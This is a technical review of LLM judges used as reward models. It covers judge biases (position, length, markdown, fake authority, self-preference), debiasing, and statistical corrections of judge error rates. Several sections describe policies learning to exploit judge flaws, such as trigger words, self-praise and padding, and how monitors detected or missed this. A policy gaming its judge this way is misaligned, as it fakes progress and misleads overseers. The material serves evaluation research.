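A fixed test gives every labelled comparison the same weight, but optimisation selects the answers with the highest scores. Suppose a judge ranks 99% of a model's answers perfectly but gives the other 1%, which are all terrible, the highest possible score. Its accuracy on random pairs of answers would be about 98%. But best-of-n sampling with this judge would pick a terrible answer whenever the n answers included one, which would happen about 10% of the time for n = 10 and 63% for n = 100.

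Suppose another judge gets 15% of pairs wrong, but only when the two answers are almost equally good. It would score lower on the fixed test but choose much better answers.

In reinforcement learning, the policy may learn to always write a kind of answer that the judge overrates, even if the test set had no example of it. If the starting model writes such an answer once in 100,000 attempts, a test set of a few thousand answers will probably contain none. Judges with nearly equal agreement with human labels have produced opposite training results.

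Wen, Lou and colleagues found some direct evidence that it matters where a judge makes errors. The most useful test pairs for best-of-n contained a middling answer and a poor one, while those for reinforcement learning, which moved the policy further, contained a very good answer and a middling one. As the policy improves, the judge has to make finer distinctions among good answers, and its accuracy on poor ones matters less.

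In the same study, taking the test answers from the policy's own starting model did not consistently improve prediction. Adding answers from later checkpoints could still help, because they are more likely to contain errors the policy learned during training.

### A cheap first screen

Fixed tests are still worth running because a judge that can't tell right answers from similar-looking wrong ones is unlikely to be a good source of reward. They are also less expensive than training policies and collecting votes, which cost enough that Frick and colleagues limited their experiment to nine reward models. Once the labels exist, a fixed test only requires the judge to score a few thousand answers, so developers can try dozens of judges and prompts.

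The test should resemble the judge's intended use. A test for a judge used in training should include several plausible answers to each prompt, taken from different models, and report results for each category as well as the average. Wen, Lou and colleagues found that when the budget limits how many answers can be scored, it is generally better to have more answers per prompt than more prompts. The advantage shrank when they counted the cost of labelling, and largely disappeared for reinforcement learning.

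Small differences in accuracy between the leading judges are a poor reason to choose one over another. Developers can instead run best-of-n with a few of them, increasing n, and have people or a held-out judge check the selected answers. This needs no training and can expose errors too rare to show up in an accuracy score, though not errors on answers the starting model almost never writes.

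## Which features of an answer bias an LLM judge?

An LLM judge is biased if its verdicts depend on something unrelated to the quality of the answers, such as their order in the prompt. To measure a bias, researchers change only that feature and check whether the verdict changes.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang et al., 2023), the first systematic study of LLM judges, described three biases. Position bias is a preference for an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Verbosity bias is a preference for longer answers even when they are no better. Self-enhancement bias, which most researchers now call self-preference, is a judge's preference for its own answers. Later studies added biases related to formatting and tone.

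### Position

Researchers usually test for position bias by showing the judge the same two answers in both orders. Zheng and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 twice on each of MT-Bench's 80 questions to get pairs of similar answers. GPT-4's verdicts were consistent on 65% of pairs, and it favoured whichever answer came first on 30%. Claude-v1 was consistent on 24% and favoured the first answer on 75%. Some of Claude-v1's bias was a preference for the name "Assistant A". When the researchers renamed the assistants, it favoured the first answer on only 11% of pairs and the second on 29%.

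A judge that tossed a coin would also contradict itself half the time, so inconsistent verdicts don't prove position bias. If a judge ignores the content and picks the first answer with probability q, the chance that swapping the order changes the winner is

reversal rate = q² + (1 − q)²

In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), judges from Google's Gemma family had a reversal rate of 79%, which implies that they picked the first answer about 88% of the time. Judges from the Qwen family reversed 42% of their verdicts. This is below the 50% expected from random choice, so the cause could be either noise or a mild position bias.

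Measuring the direction of the preference avoids this problem. In *Reliability without Validity*, the first answer's win rate was 0.2 percentage points away from 50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19.2 points away for Qwen 3 8B. The direction also varies. In English comparisons from the multilingual benchmark *PRIMEAPE* (2026), where judges saw each pair in both orders, they picked the answer shown first both times in 18.9% of cases and the answer shown second both times in 2.2%. But in *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly preferred the summary shown second. Among 908 comparisons where the order affected its verdict, it picked the summary shown second both times in 794 and the one shown first both times in one.

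The newest judges seem to do better. In tests from October 2026, *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found no position bias in any of that year's LLM judges.

The result also depends on how hard the test is. *Judging the Judges*, a 2026 paper by Sadman Kabir Soumik (not the 2024 paper on Scott's pi with the same title), calls position bias negligible in five judges from 2024 and 2025. But the test used two identical answers, which the judges of 2023 always called a tie even though they were strongly biased on similar ones. The order still seemed to matter on real pairs from MT-Bench. When Soumik accepted a winner only if both orders agreed, ties rose from 3% to 14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4% to 21% for GPT-4o.

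When two answers are close in quality, a judge that can't declare a tie is more likely to reverse its choice if their order is swapped. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges had to choose between summaries. Swapping the order changed the winner in 24% of pairs for GPT-OSS-120B and 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

### Length and elaboration

Zheng and colleagues tested for verbosity bias by comparing answers with the same content but different lengths. They took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, and put the reworded list above the original. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the longer answer in 91% of cases, and GPT-4 preferred it in 9%.

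*Judging the Judges* uses two kinds of answer pairs. In 50 pairs, a model expanded a short answer without adding facts, so a fair judge should call a tie. In another 25, Soumik cut a full answer to about 40% of its length, so the longer one was better. Each preference score below is the share of verdicts for the longer (or markdown) answer minus the share for the other, so zero means no overall preference.

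| Judge | Preference for the longer answer | Chose the full answer over the cut one | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 88% | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% | +0.68 |

Soumik concludes that Llama and the two Gemini models favour length, Claude penalises filler, and GPT-4o is neutral. The bias towards length is well supported for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But with 50 pairs, the margin of error can be as large as ±0.28, so Claude's score might not differ from zero. That score also changed sign, to +0.06, when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning.

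Judges may respond to the appearance of substance more than to length. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini always preferred an answer with an extra authoritative-sounding clause that contained no information, but it marked down answers with obvious filler.

Longer answers are often better, so some preference for them is reasonable. *PRIMEAPE* therefore compares judges with human raters. GPT-4o-mini favoured longer answers 11.3 points more than people did, and Llama 3.3 70B 9.9 points more. When people called a tie but the judge did not, the judge picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time. Two small judges favoured length about 2 points less than people did, but a low bias can be a sign of poor judgement, since a judge choosing at random would not favour longer answers at all. Excluding the three least valid judges raised the average bias from 4.7 to 6.5 points.

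Newer judges still have a length bias, although they seem to have lost their position bias. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* found length bias in the LLM judges of 2026. Evaluators can adjust for length after judging with a regression.

### Formatting

The last column of the table comes from pairs of answers with the same content, one in markdown (headings, bullet points and bold text) and one in plain prose. The judges saw each pair in both orders. Four of the five judges strongly preferred markdown. For every judge except Llama, this preference was larger than any preference about length.

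Markdown can make an answer easier to read, so Soumik compared the judges' choices with people's. Two annotators, one of them Soumik, chose the markdown version in 57% of 60 verdicts, while the four judges chose it for 73% to 97% of the same pairs. With so few verdicts, the gap is clear for the judges near 97% but not for those near 73%. The judges' preference for markdown was generally strongest on technical and factual questions and weakest on creative writing. Claude Sonnet 4 always chose markdown for maths but had no preference between the two versions for stories.

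Formatting can strongly bias a judge between equally good answers, but it matters much less when the difference in quality is large, such as when one answer is wrong. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, formatted wrong maths solutions with equations and step headings and left the correct ones in plain text. Claude Opus 4.6 still chose the correct solution 97.6% of the time, and the weakest of the three judges, Gemma 4, did so 91.2% of the time.

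### Confident and authoritative tone

Yin and colleagues tested tone in a similar way, using questions that tempt people to repeat common misconceptions. They tested authority by adding invented studies and institutions to the wrong answers, and confidence by writing the wrong answers in definite language and the correct ones in hedged language.

Confidence rarely misled judges, which chose the correct answer between 92% and 99% of the time. They were much less accurate when faced with fake authority. Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly 78.8% of the time, GPT-OSS-120B 71.2% and Gemma 4 51.0%, which is little better than guessing. Some of these errors may have nothing to do with the citations, but the published comparison can't show how many because it doesn't report accuracy for the same answers without them.

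### Self-preference

Suppose a model judges its own answers against its rivals' and prefers its own 70% of the time. It may be biased towards its own work, or its answers may be better. The win rate alone can't distinguish these explanations, because a stronger model will tend to win more often even if it judges fairly.

Zheng and colleagues compared LLM judges' verdicts with human votes to test whether the judges favour their own answers. GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate than people did, and Claude-v1 gave itself a 25% higher one. But both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, so the researchers left the question open.

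Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to hold quality constant. Twenty models answered 100 questions, and two other models, GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer out of 10. Two answers counted as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 points. Each of the 20 models then judged its own answers against equally good ones, in both orders. The measure is

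self-preference = (share of pairs where the judge picks its own answer in both orders) − (share of pairs by other models where it picks a designated answer in both orders)

| Judge | Picks its own answer | Baseline | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | +15.2 points |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 points |
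| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 points |

Eight models significantly favoured their own answers and nine significantly favoured other models' answers. More capable models were not reliably less biased.

The baseline corrects for less than Yang and colleagues suggest when they say it removes general preferences for a style or length. Their definition counts each pair of other models' answers twice, once with each answer as the designated one. The baseline is therefore half the rate at which the judge gives consistent verdicts, and it can't exceed 50%. A judge that rates bulleted lists highly, and writes many of them, would still appear biased towards its own answers.

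The measure also depends on the two scoring models. In 79.8% of deliberately close cases, their scores matched human experts' judgments of whether the answers were equally good. If the models overrate Claude's answers, Claude's answers in the supposedly equal pairs will be weaker, and a fair Claude judge will appear to be biased against its own answers.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested LLM judges on material with no writing style. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200 sentences. The same models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 without knowing which model had made each one.

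Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores than the others' selections. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, with 4.88 for its own and 3.79 for the others, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections among the best. The researchers adjusted for each judge's strictness and the quality of each model's selections, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything similar scores. The remaining self-preference was 0.003 points, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.06.

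This doesn't rule out self-preference in ordinary evaluation, where a judge might recognise its own prose. An average near zero can also hide opposite biases, and the researchers found large differences between judges when they analysed all ten.

### Author labels

Chae and colleagues got a very different result when they told judges the supposed source of each selection. They paired selections that a judge had scored almost equally, then described each one as either the judge's own or another language model's. The same selection scored 0.43 points higher when labeled as the judge's own, while its true source made almost no difference.

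All ten judges scored selections higher when they were labelled as the judge's own work than when they were labelled as another model's. Compared with its scores for unlabelled selections, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 0.30 points more to those labelled as its own and 0.34 points less to those labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 mainly raised scores for the "own" label, while GPT-5.5 mainly lowered scores for the other label. In a repeat of the test with research proposals, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points out of 10 but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12.

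A filename can bias a judge by suggesting who wrote the text. In *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026), judges slightly preferred texts whose filenames suggested a human author over texts whose filenames suggested a language model. The effect on a particular text was often larger than the average effect. Evaluators can prevent this bias by removing names and other metadata before judging.

### Swapping the order and warning the judge

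Zheng and colleagues proposed two remedies for position bias. One is to run each comparison in both orders and declare a tie if the verdicts differ. The other is to randomise the order, as in human evaluation.

In *Judging the Judges*, the first remedy raised all five judges' agreement with people on MT-Bench by 0.7 to 4.7 points. On LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better but the other looks appealing, it lowered agreement by 1.5 to 11.1 points. Ties probably explain much of the difference. People called 24% of the MT-Bench pairs ties, so a tie was often the right verdict there, but a tie is always wrong on LLMBar.

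Asking for step-by-step reasoning was safer. It raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement from 58.0% to 65.2% on MT-Bench and from 74.0% to 87.0% on LLMBar. It also reduced the model's preference for markdown from +0.68 to +0.49. But no strategy reduced length bias in all five judges, and reasoning moved GPT-4o from almost neutral to +0.26.

Yin and colleagues compared two further remedies. One is to warn the judge about a specific bias before it reads the answers. The other is to have the judge criticise its first verdict for that bias and then decide again. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts or, for position bias, the percentage of verdicts that stayed the same in both orders of the answers.

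| Bias | Claude Opus 4.6: standard | Warned | Self-critique | Gemma 4: standard | Warned | Self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 78.8 | 90.6 | 84.4 | 51.0 | 74.8 | 65.6 |
| Length | 94.0 | 95.2 | 98.6 | 76.4 | 75.4 | 91.6 |
| Formatting | 97.6 | 96.8 | 98.4 | 91.2 | 90.8 | 95.6 |
| Position | 87.4 | 85.6 | 91.8 | 83.7 | 86.4 | 87.8 |

The warning worked best against fake authority. Without help, Claude Opus 4.6 made 106 errors on that test. The warning corrected 62 of them and self-critique corrected 28. In its self-critiques, the judge often identified a citation as fabricated but still concluded that its verdict was unbiased. Self-critique was more reliable overall, with gains in 20 of 21 combinations of judge and bias, but it requires extra model calls.

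These tests can't detect overcorrection. In the authority test, the answer with citations was always the wrong one. A judge that marked down every answer with citations would get a perfect score, but it would also mark down good answers that cite real sources.

To reduce self-preference, Yang and colleagues had judges choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then picked the answer that won on most of these criteria. This reduced the bias by 31.5% on average among the models with the largest biases.

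### Random errors and errors a policy can trigger

A policy can learn to write longer answers, add headings or invent citations, but it can't exploit a judge's position bias if the order of the answers is randomised. Suppose a judge picks the first answer 30% of the time regardless of content, and otherwise picks the better answer 90% of the time. With random order, it picks the better answer 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 78% of the time. The bias makes the reward noisier, but the reward still favours better answers.

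Gupta and Joshi (2026) center *Checking the Checkers*, their review of 58 studies of faulty automatic rewards, on the distinction between random and systematic errors. Random errors depend only on whether an answer is right, while systematic errors depend on some other property of the answer, such as whether it contains a keyword. A systematic false positive is exploitable if the policy can produce that property often enough for training to reinforce it.

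For random errors in a pass-or-fail reward, the strength of the training signal is

J = 1 − (false positive rate) − (false negative rate)

If a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, J is the difference, 0.6, which is how much more reward a correct answer earns on average than a wrong one. When J is zero, the reward carries no information about correctness, and when J is negative, wrong answers earn more on average.

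Policies can learn despite a lot of random error in their rewards. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, which makes J only 0.2. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still scored 72.0% on a maths test, compared with 75.9% when no rewards were reversed. But a Llama model collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed.

Exploitable errors can be far worse. Egashira and colleagues trained policies on arithmetic with a checker that accepted wrong answers if they contained a trigger. With the trigger "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%, versus 85.6% with a correct checker. With the opening "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. When a trigger worked only half the time, the policy did not exploit it.

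Position bias matters less in training than its prominence in the literature suggests, as long as developers randomise the order of the answers. Length, formatting and false authority are more dangerous because the policy controls them. A policy could also partly exploit self-preference by learning to imitate the style a judge favours in its own answers.

### Planting biases in a judge

For LLM judges, Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues that gave a bonus to answers with a chosen feature. The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight combinations of feature and task set, starting after 68 to 478 training steps.

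The odds ratio in the table compares how common the feature was in good and poor answers during the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers. The last column gives the trained policy's score on a related benchmark. Training without a planted bias gave scores of 33.3 for instruction following and 47.4 for medicine.

| Tasks | Feature with a bonus | Odds ratio | Exploitation began at step | Benchmark score |
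|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| Instruction following | Fixed format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| Instruction following | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |
| Instruction following | Blessings | – | Never | – |
| Medicine | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
| Medicine | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
| Medicine | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |
| Medicine | Fixed format | – | Never | – |

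In both sets of tasks, the policy exploited features sooner when they correlated more strongly with good answers, probably because ordinary training had already encouraged them. The two biases it never exploited involved behaviour that was rare on those tasks, and it might have discovered them in a longer run. Self-praise was the last bias the policy exploited in each set, but it did the most damage.

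Once the policy began exploiting a feature, the share of answers with that feature rose by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps in five of the six runs. The exception was the fixed format, which the policy could produce only 66% of the time when asked, compared with at least 95% for the other features. A larger bonus did not speed up the increase.

An AI agent looked for exploitation by comparing answers from early and late in training, without access to the unbiased score. It found exploitation in all six runs, and its estimates of the starting step were off by an average of 20 steps. Monitors that examined one step at a time missed the exploitation in three of the runs.

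Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predicted which flaw a policy would exploit first. They multiplied how often the starting policy produced each kind of bad answer by how often the judge accepted it. Suppose a judge accepts one kind 90% of the time, but the policy writes it only once in 10,000 answers. The judge accepts another kind only 30% of the time, but the policy writes it once in 100. The second kind is rewarded about 33 times as often, so training will probably reinforce it first.

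The product identified the first exploited flaw in all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, while the judge's acceptance rate alone identified it in only six. The researchers had fine-tuned the policies to produce these bad answers more often, because the answers were otherwise too rare for exploitation to begin within 300 steps.

Besides testing the judge, developers therefore need to sample answers from the policy and count how often each feature appears. Length deserves particular attention because every policy can vary it, and longer answers are often better at the start of training.

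## Can statistics correct a biased judge?

If a judge's bias is consistent, evaluators can try to estimate it and subtract it from the results. Some methods use only the judge's verdicts, while others also need a sample of human labels.

### Length-controlled win rates

The best-known correction is for length. In the AlpacaEval benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with a baseline's, and models could raise their win rates just by writing more. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed this by comparing GPT-4 Turbo with its own standard answers, which were the baseline. It won 22.9% of comparisons when asked to be concise and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible.

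Their correction fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

P(judge prefers the model's answer) = σ(model term + length term + instruction term)

The model term is the overall difference in quality between the model and the baseline. The instruction term allows for the baseline finding some instructions harder than others. The length term is

φ × tanh(difference in length / standard deviation of the differences)

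where φ measures how strongly length affects the verdicts on this model. The tanh function levels off, so the first hundred extra words matter more than the fifth hundred.

The next step sets the length difference to zero for every instruction, keeps the other terms, and averages the predicted probabilities. This average estimates how often the judge would have preferred the model's answers if they had been as long as the baseline's. Suppose φ is 0.8, the other two terms are zero, and an answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is 0.8 × tanh(1) = 0.61, so the model has a 65% chance of winning. Setting the length difference to zero lowers the chance to 50%.

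The table shows win rates for three models under each instruction about length.

| Model | Concise: raw | Concise: corrected | Standard: raw | Standard: corrected | Detailed: raw | Detailed: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 41.9% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 64.3% | 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 23.0% | 18.3% | 23.7% | 24.6% | 23.2% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 18.2% | 15.7% | 25.3% | 24.4% | 30.3% |

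The correction removed nearly all the effect for Mixtral but left a range of 12 points for Claude 2.1. Some of that range may reflect real differences in quality, since a more detailed answer can be more useful.

The correction also raised the benchmark's Spearman correlation with the Chatbot Arena ranking from 0.94 to 0.98. With only 38 models in the comparison, this increase could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

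### Why comparisons alone can't separate quality from bias

*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* raises a more basic objection to this kind of correction. Suppose each answer has its own unknown quality θ and a fixed feature x, such as 1 for an elaborate answer and 0 for a terse one. The judge's bias towards the feature is c, and κ is its preference for the answer it sees first. With answer A shown first, the Bradley–Terry model becomes

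P(A preferred to B) = σ(θ_A − θ_B + c(x_A − x_B) + κ)

Now choose any number δ. Add δx to the quality of every answer and subtract δ from the bias. The expression inside the brackets becomes

(θ_A + δx_A) − (θ_B + δx_B) + (c − δ)(x_A − x_B) + κ = θ_A − θ_B + c(x_A − x_B) + κ

The δ terms cancel, so every comparison has the same probability as before. No set of verdicts can therefore provide evidence for one value of δ over another.

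Suppose a judge consistently scores elaborate answers two points above terse ones. The elaborate answers might be two points better and the judge unbiased. They might also be equally good, with the judge biased by two points, or one point worse, with the judge biased by three. All three explanations predict the same verdicts for every pair. Position bias doesn't have this problem, because evaluators can show the judge the same two answers in both orders.

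The researchers confirmed this on 48 sets of real verdicts. They changed c by up to one point in either direction and refitted everything else. The log-likelihood, which measures how well the model fits the data, changed by 0.0000 nats. The result was the same in the largest sets, which had 26 times as many comparisons as the smallest.

Fitting software still returns an estimate of the bias because it usually includes a prior, an assumption made before seeing any data about which values are likely. With the usual prior, the software attributes to bias any part of an answer's apparent quality that varies with the feature. This is correct only if true quality is unrelated to the feature.

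### When does length correction help?

In simulations, the correction helped less as the correlation between quality and length increased. It became harmful at a correlation between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the settings.

Correcting for length made results worse on two real datasets where longer answers tended to be better. On SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries with human scores, the method found 43% of the best summaries with the correction, down from 52% without it. On Nectar, where GPT-4 ranked seven answers to each prompt, the share of the best answers found fell from 58% to 52%.

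In one part of LLMBar, the worse answers look deceptively good. Correcting for length and formatting there raised GPT-4o-mini's agreement with the human labels from 58% to 86%. But the researchers used human labels to fit the correction, so the improvement isn't evidence that a correction fitted without labels would work.

Correcting for length can make it harder to track a policy's progress through training. Longer answers are often better at first but may later be mere padding, so the same correction could hide real progress early in training and remove a real bias later.

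The researchers propose two remedies. The first is to collect a few trusted labels and apply the correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with them at least as well as the uncorrected one. In 6,000 simulated decisions for each number of labels, this rule wrongly applied the correction twice with five labels and never with ten or more. But it often failed to apply a correction that would have helped. Even with 40 labels, it applied the correction in only 59% of the cases where length was irrelevant to quality.

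The second remedy is to show the judge the same content at two lengths. Both versions have the same quality term, so it cancels when the judge compares them, leaving only c and κ. In the experiment above, this design made the log-likelihood vary by 10.8 nats with 8 pieces of content and by 172.7 nats with 40, so the data could determine the bias. Applying this to a policy's own answers is difficult because someone has to rewrite them at a different length without changing their quality.

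The researchers also tested the correction on fifteen judges. They built sets of 30 answers from true and false statements, so they knew which five in each set were best. They then added empty but authoritative-sounding clauses to some answers, regardless of quality. The table shows the share of the best five that each judge's verdicts identified.

| Judge | Estimated bias (c) | Uncorrected | Corrected |
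|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +1.78 | 50% | 82% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | +1.45 | 64% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | +1.32 | 60% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-chat | +1.00 | 80% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | +0.98 | 56% | 76% |
| Phi-4 | +0.34 | 86% | 92% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.50 | 93% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | −0.98 | 12% | 8% |
| Seven others, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 | +0.05 to +0.63 | 100% | 100% |

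The correction helped cheap judges that were competent but biased. It made no difference to seven stronger ones, which had already found all five answers. The gains were statistically significant only for the Llama and Qwen judges, because the researchers tested the other three strongly biased judges on just three to five sets of answers. The test also favoured the correction, because it was designed so that elaboration had nothing to do with quality.

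### Does the objection apply to AlpacaEval?

The proof doesn't apply directly to AlpacaEval's regression because it depends on each answer having its own quality term, which can absorb any change in the estimated bias. AlpacaEval gives each model a single quality term for all 805 instructions, while the length difference varies between instructions. Changing φ therefore shifts predictions by different amounts, which a single quality term can't offset. The data can determine φ unless the length difference is nearly constant or closely follows the difficulty of the instructions.

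But φ measures an association between length and winning, which may not be bias. If a model writes longer answers on topics it knows well, its longer answers will win more often even if the judge is fair. The regression would count this as length bias and remove it.

Dubois and colleagues demonstrated the problem with an attack. They cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except for those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the regression attributed the losses to length and raised it to 25.9%. Adding a penalty for large values of φ reduced this to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw figure.

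AlpacaEval's correction avoids the mathematical problem but makes a similar assumption: that a model's longer answers are no better than its shorter ones for instructions of similar difficulty.

### Correcting with human labels

Human labels supply the information that the judge's verdicts lack. Suppose a judge passes or fails each answer. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of good answers it passes, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of bad answers it passes. If a share p of the answers are good, the judge's overall pass rate q is

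q = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

Solving for p gives

p = (q − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges. Evaluators have people label a calibration set of answers, use those labels to estimate the judge's two error rates, and then correct the judge's pass rate on a much larger set.

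Suppose a judge has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.2, and it passes 62% of a policy's answers. The corrected estimate of the share of good answers is (0.62 − 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.60, or 60%.

An uncorrected pass rate can be too high or too low. Lee and colleagues show that a judge that passes 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones overrates any model with fewer than 75% good answers and underrates any model with more. The judge also understates differences between models: if its error rates stay the same, a 10-point increase in the share of good answers raises the pass rate by only 6 points.

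### Why calibration must use the trained policy's answers

The error rates may not stay the same during training. Suppose the policy in the example learns to write bad answers that look good, which raises the judge's FPR from 0.2 to 0.5, while the share of good answers remains 60%. The pass rate becomes

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74

An evaluator who still uses the old error rates will calculate (0.74 − 0.2) / 0.7 = 0.77. The policy hasn't improved at all, but the raw pass rate has risen by 12 points and the corrected figure by 17. The correction has made the error larger. In general, an outdated FPR inflates the estimate by

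(1 − p) × (rise in FPR) / (old TPR − old FPR)

The denominator is J, the measure of a judge's signal from the previous section, so the same change causes a larger error when the judge was already weak.

Measuring the error rates on the trained policy's own answers gives the correct estimate, (0.74 − 0.5) / (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.60. Evaluators therefore need new human labels for each version of the policy they assess.

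Lee and colleagues prove that the correction stays unbiased when the calibration and test answers come from different distributions, but the proof assumes that the judge's verdict depends only on whether an answer is good. The correction can therefore handle a change in the proportion of bad answers, but not a change in how convincing they are, which training against a judge tends to produce.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that a judge's error rates can differ greatly even between answers from two ordinary models. He calculated J for two judges on answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with known answers.

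| Subject | Judge | J on Gemma's answers | J on Qwen's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Maths | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In biology, the two judges could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Using the same judge error rates for both models there produced a comparison that favored the wrong model with high confidence.

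Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model and checking whether the values differ before sharing a calibration set. This requires some of the labels that sharing was meant to save. Even if the values look similar, a small remaining difference can change the result of a close comparison.

A judge that a policy has trained against may be even less reliable. At the end of the medical run in *Rubric Dropout*, the training judge had a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 81%, assuming the held-out judge was correct. J was then only 0.14, so a one-point change in the pass rate would move the corrected estimate by about seven points.

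### Prediction-powered inference

Another method uses human labels without estimating the two error rates. Prediction-powered inference takes the judge's average score on a large set of answers and adds the average difference between the human and judge scores on a small labelled sample:

estimate = (judge's average on the large set) + (human average − judge's average on the labelled sample)

Suppose the judge passes 74% of 10,000 answers. On a labelled sample of 200, it passes 75% and people pass 61%. The estimated share of all 10,000 that people would pass is 74 + (61 − 75) = 60%. The labelled answers must be a random sample from the policy being evaluated, so evaluators can't unknowingly reuse an old policy's error rates.

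If the judge's verdicts are very noisy, this estimate can be less precise than the human average alone. A refined version, PPI++, takes a weighted average of the two and, with the best weight, is never less precise than the human average. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found PPI++ more precise than the error-rate correction for pass-or-fail verdicts.

The table applies the formulas to the invented policy, assuming people label 200 randomly chosen answers and the number of judge verdicts is unlimited. The error-rate correction uses new calibration labels in both columns.

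| Method | Margin of error before training (FPR 0.2) | Margin of error after training (FPR 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | ±6.8 points | ±6.8 points |
| Error-rate correction | ±6.8 points | ±13.6 points |
| PPI++ | ±4.8 points | ±6.1 points |

In this example, the error-rate correction is no more precise than ignoring the judge, and after training it's much less precise. It uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates, and ignores their direct evidence about the policy. PPI++ uses the labels for both purposes, but it also benefits less from the judge after training.

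In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) try to get more from a small number of labels by estimating the policy's failure rate and the judge's error rates together. They restrict the error rates to a range that the labelled sample makes plausible. On tests with toxic comments and unsafe answers, this reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%. Estimating separate error rates for different levels of the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when labels were scarce. If the assumed error rates are wrong, however, the resulting bias doesn't shrink as the data grow. The method also assumes that the labelled and unlabelled answers come from the same model.

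### How many labels can a judge save?

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, calculated how much any unbiased method can gain from a judge's pass-or-fail verdicts. Even with unlimited verdicts, the judge can multiply the effective number of human labels by at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the human labels and the judge's verdicts. In the invented example, ρ² is about 0.5 before training, so 200 labels are worth about 400. After training, ρ² falls to 0.2 and the same labels are worth only 250.

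They then proved that ρ² can't exceed 0.5 if the judge agrees with the human labels no more often than the policy gives a good answer. In that case, the judge can at most double the effective number of human labels. This is likely to be a problem for new models that are better than any available judge.

A judge that agrees with people most of the time can still be subject to the limit. Suppose 90% of a policy's answers are good and the judge agrees with people 90% of the time, with its errors split equally between good answers it fails and bad answers it passes. The correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's is only 0.44, so the judge increases the effective number of labels by about a quarter.

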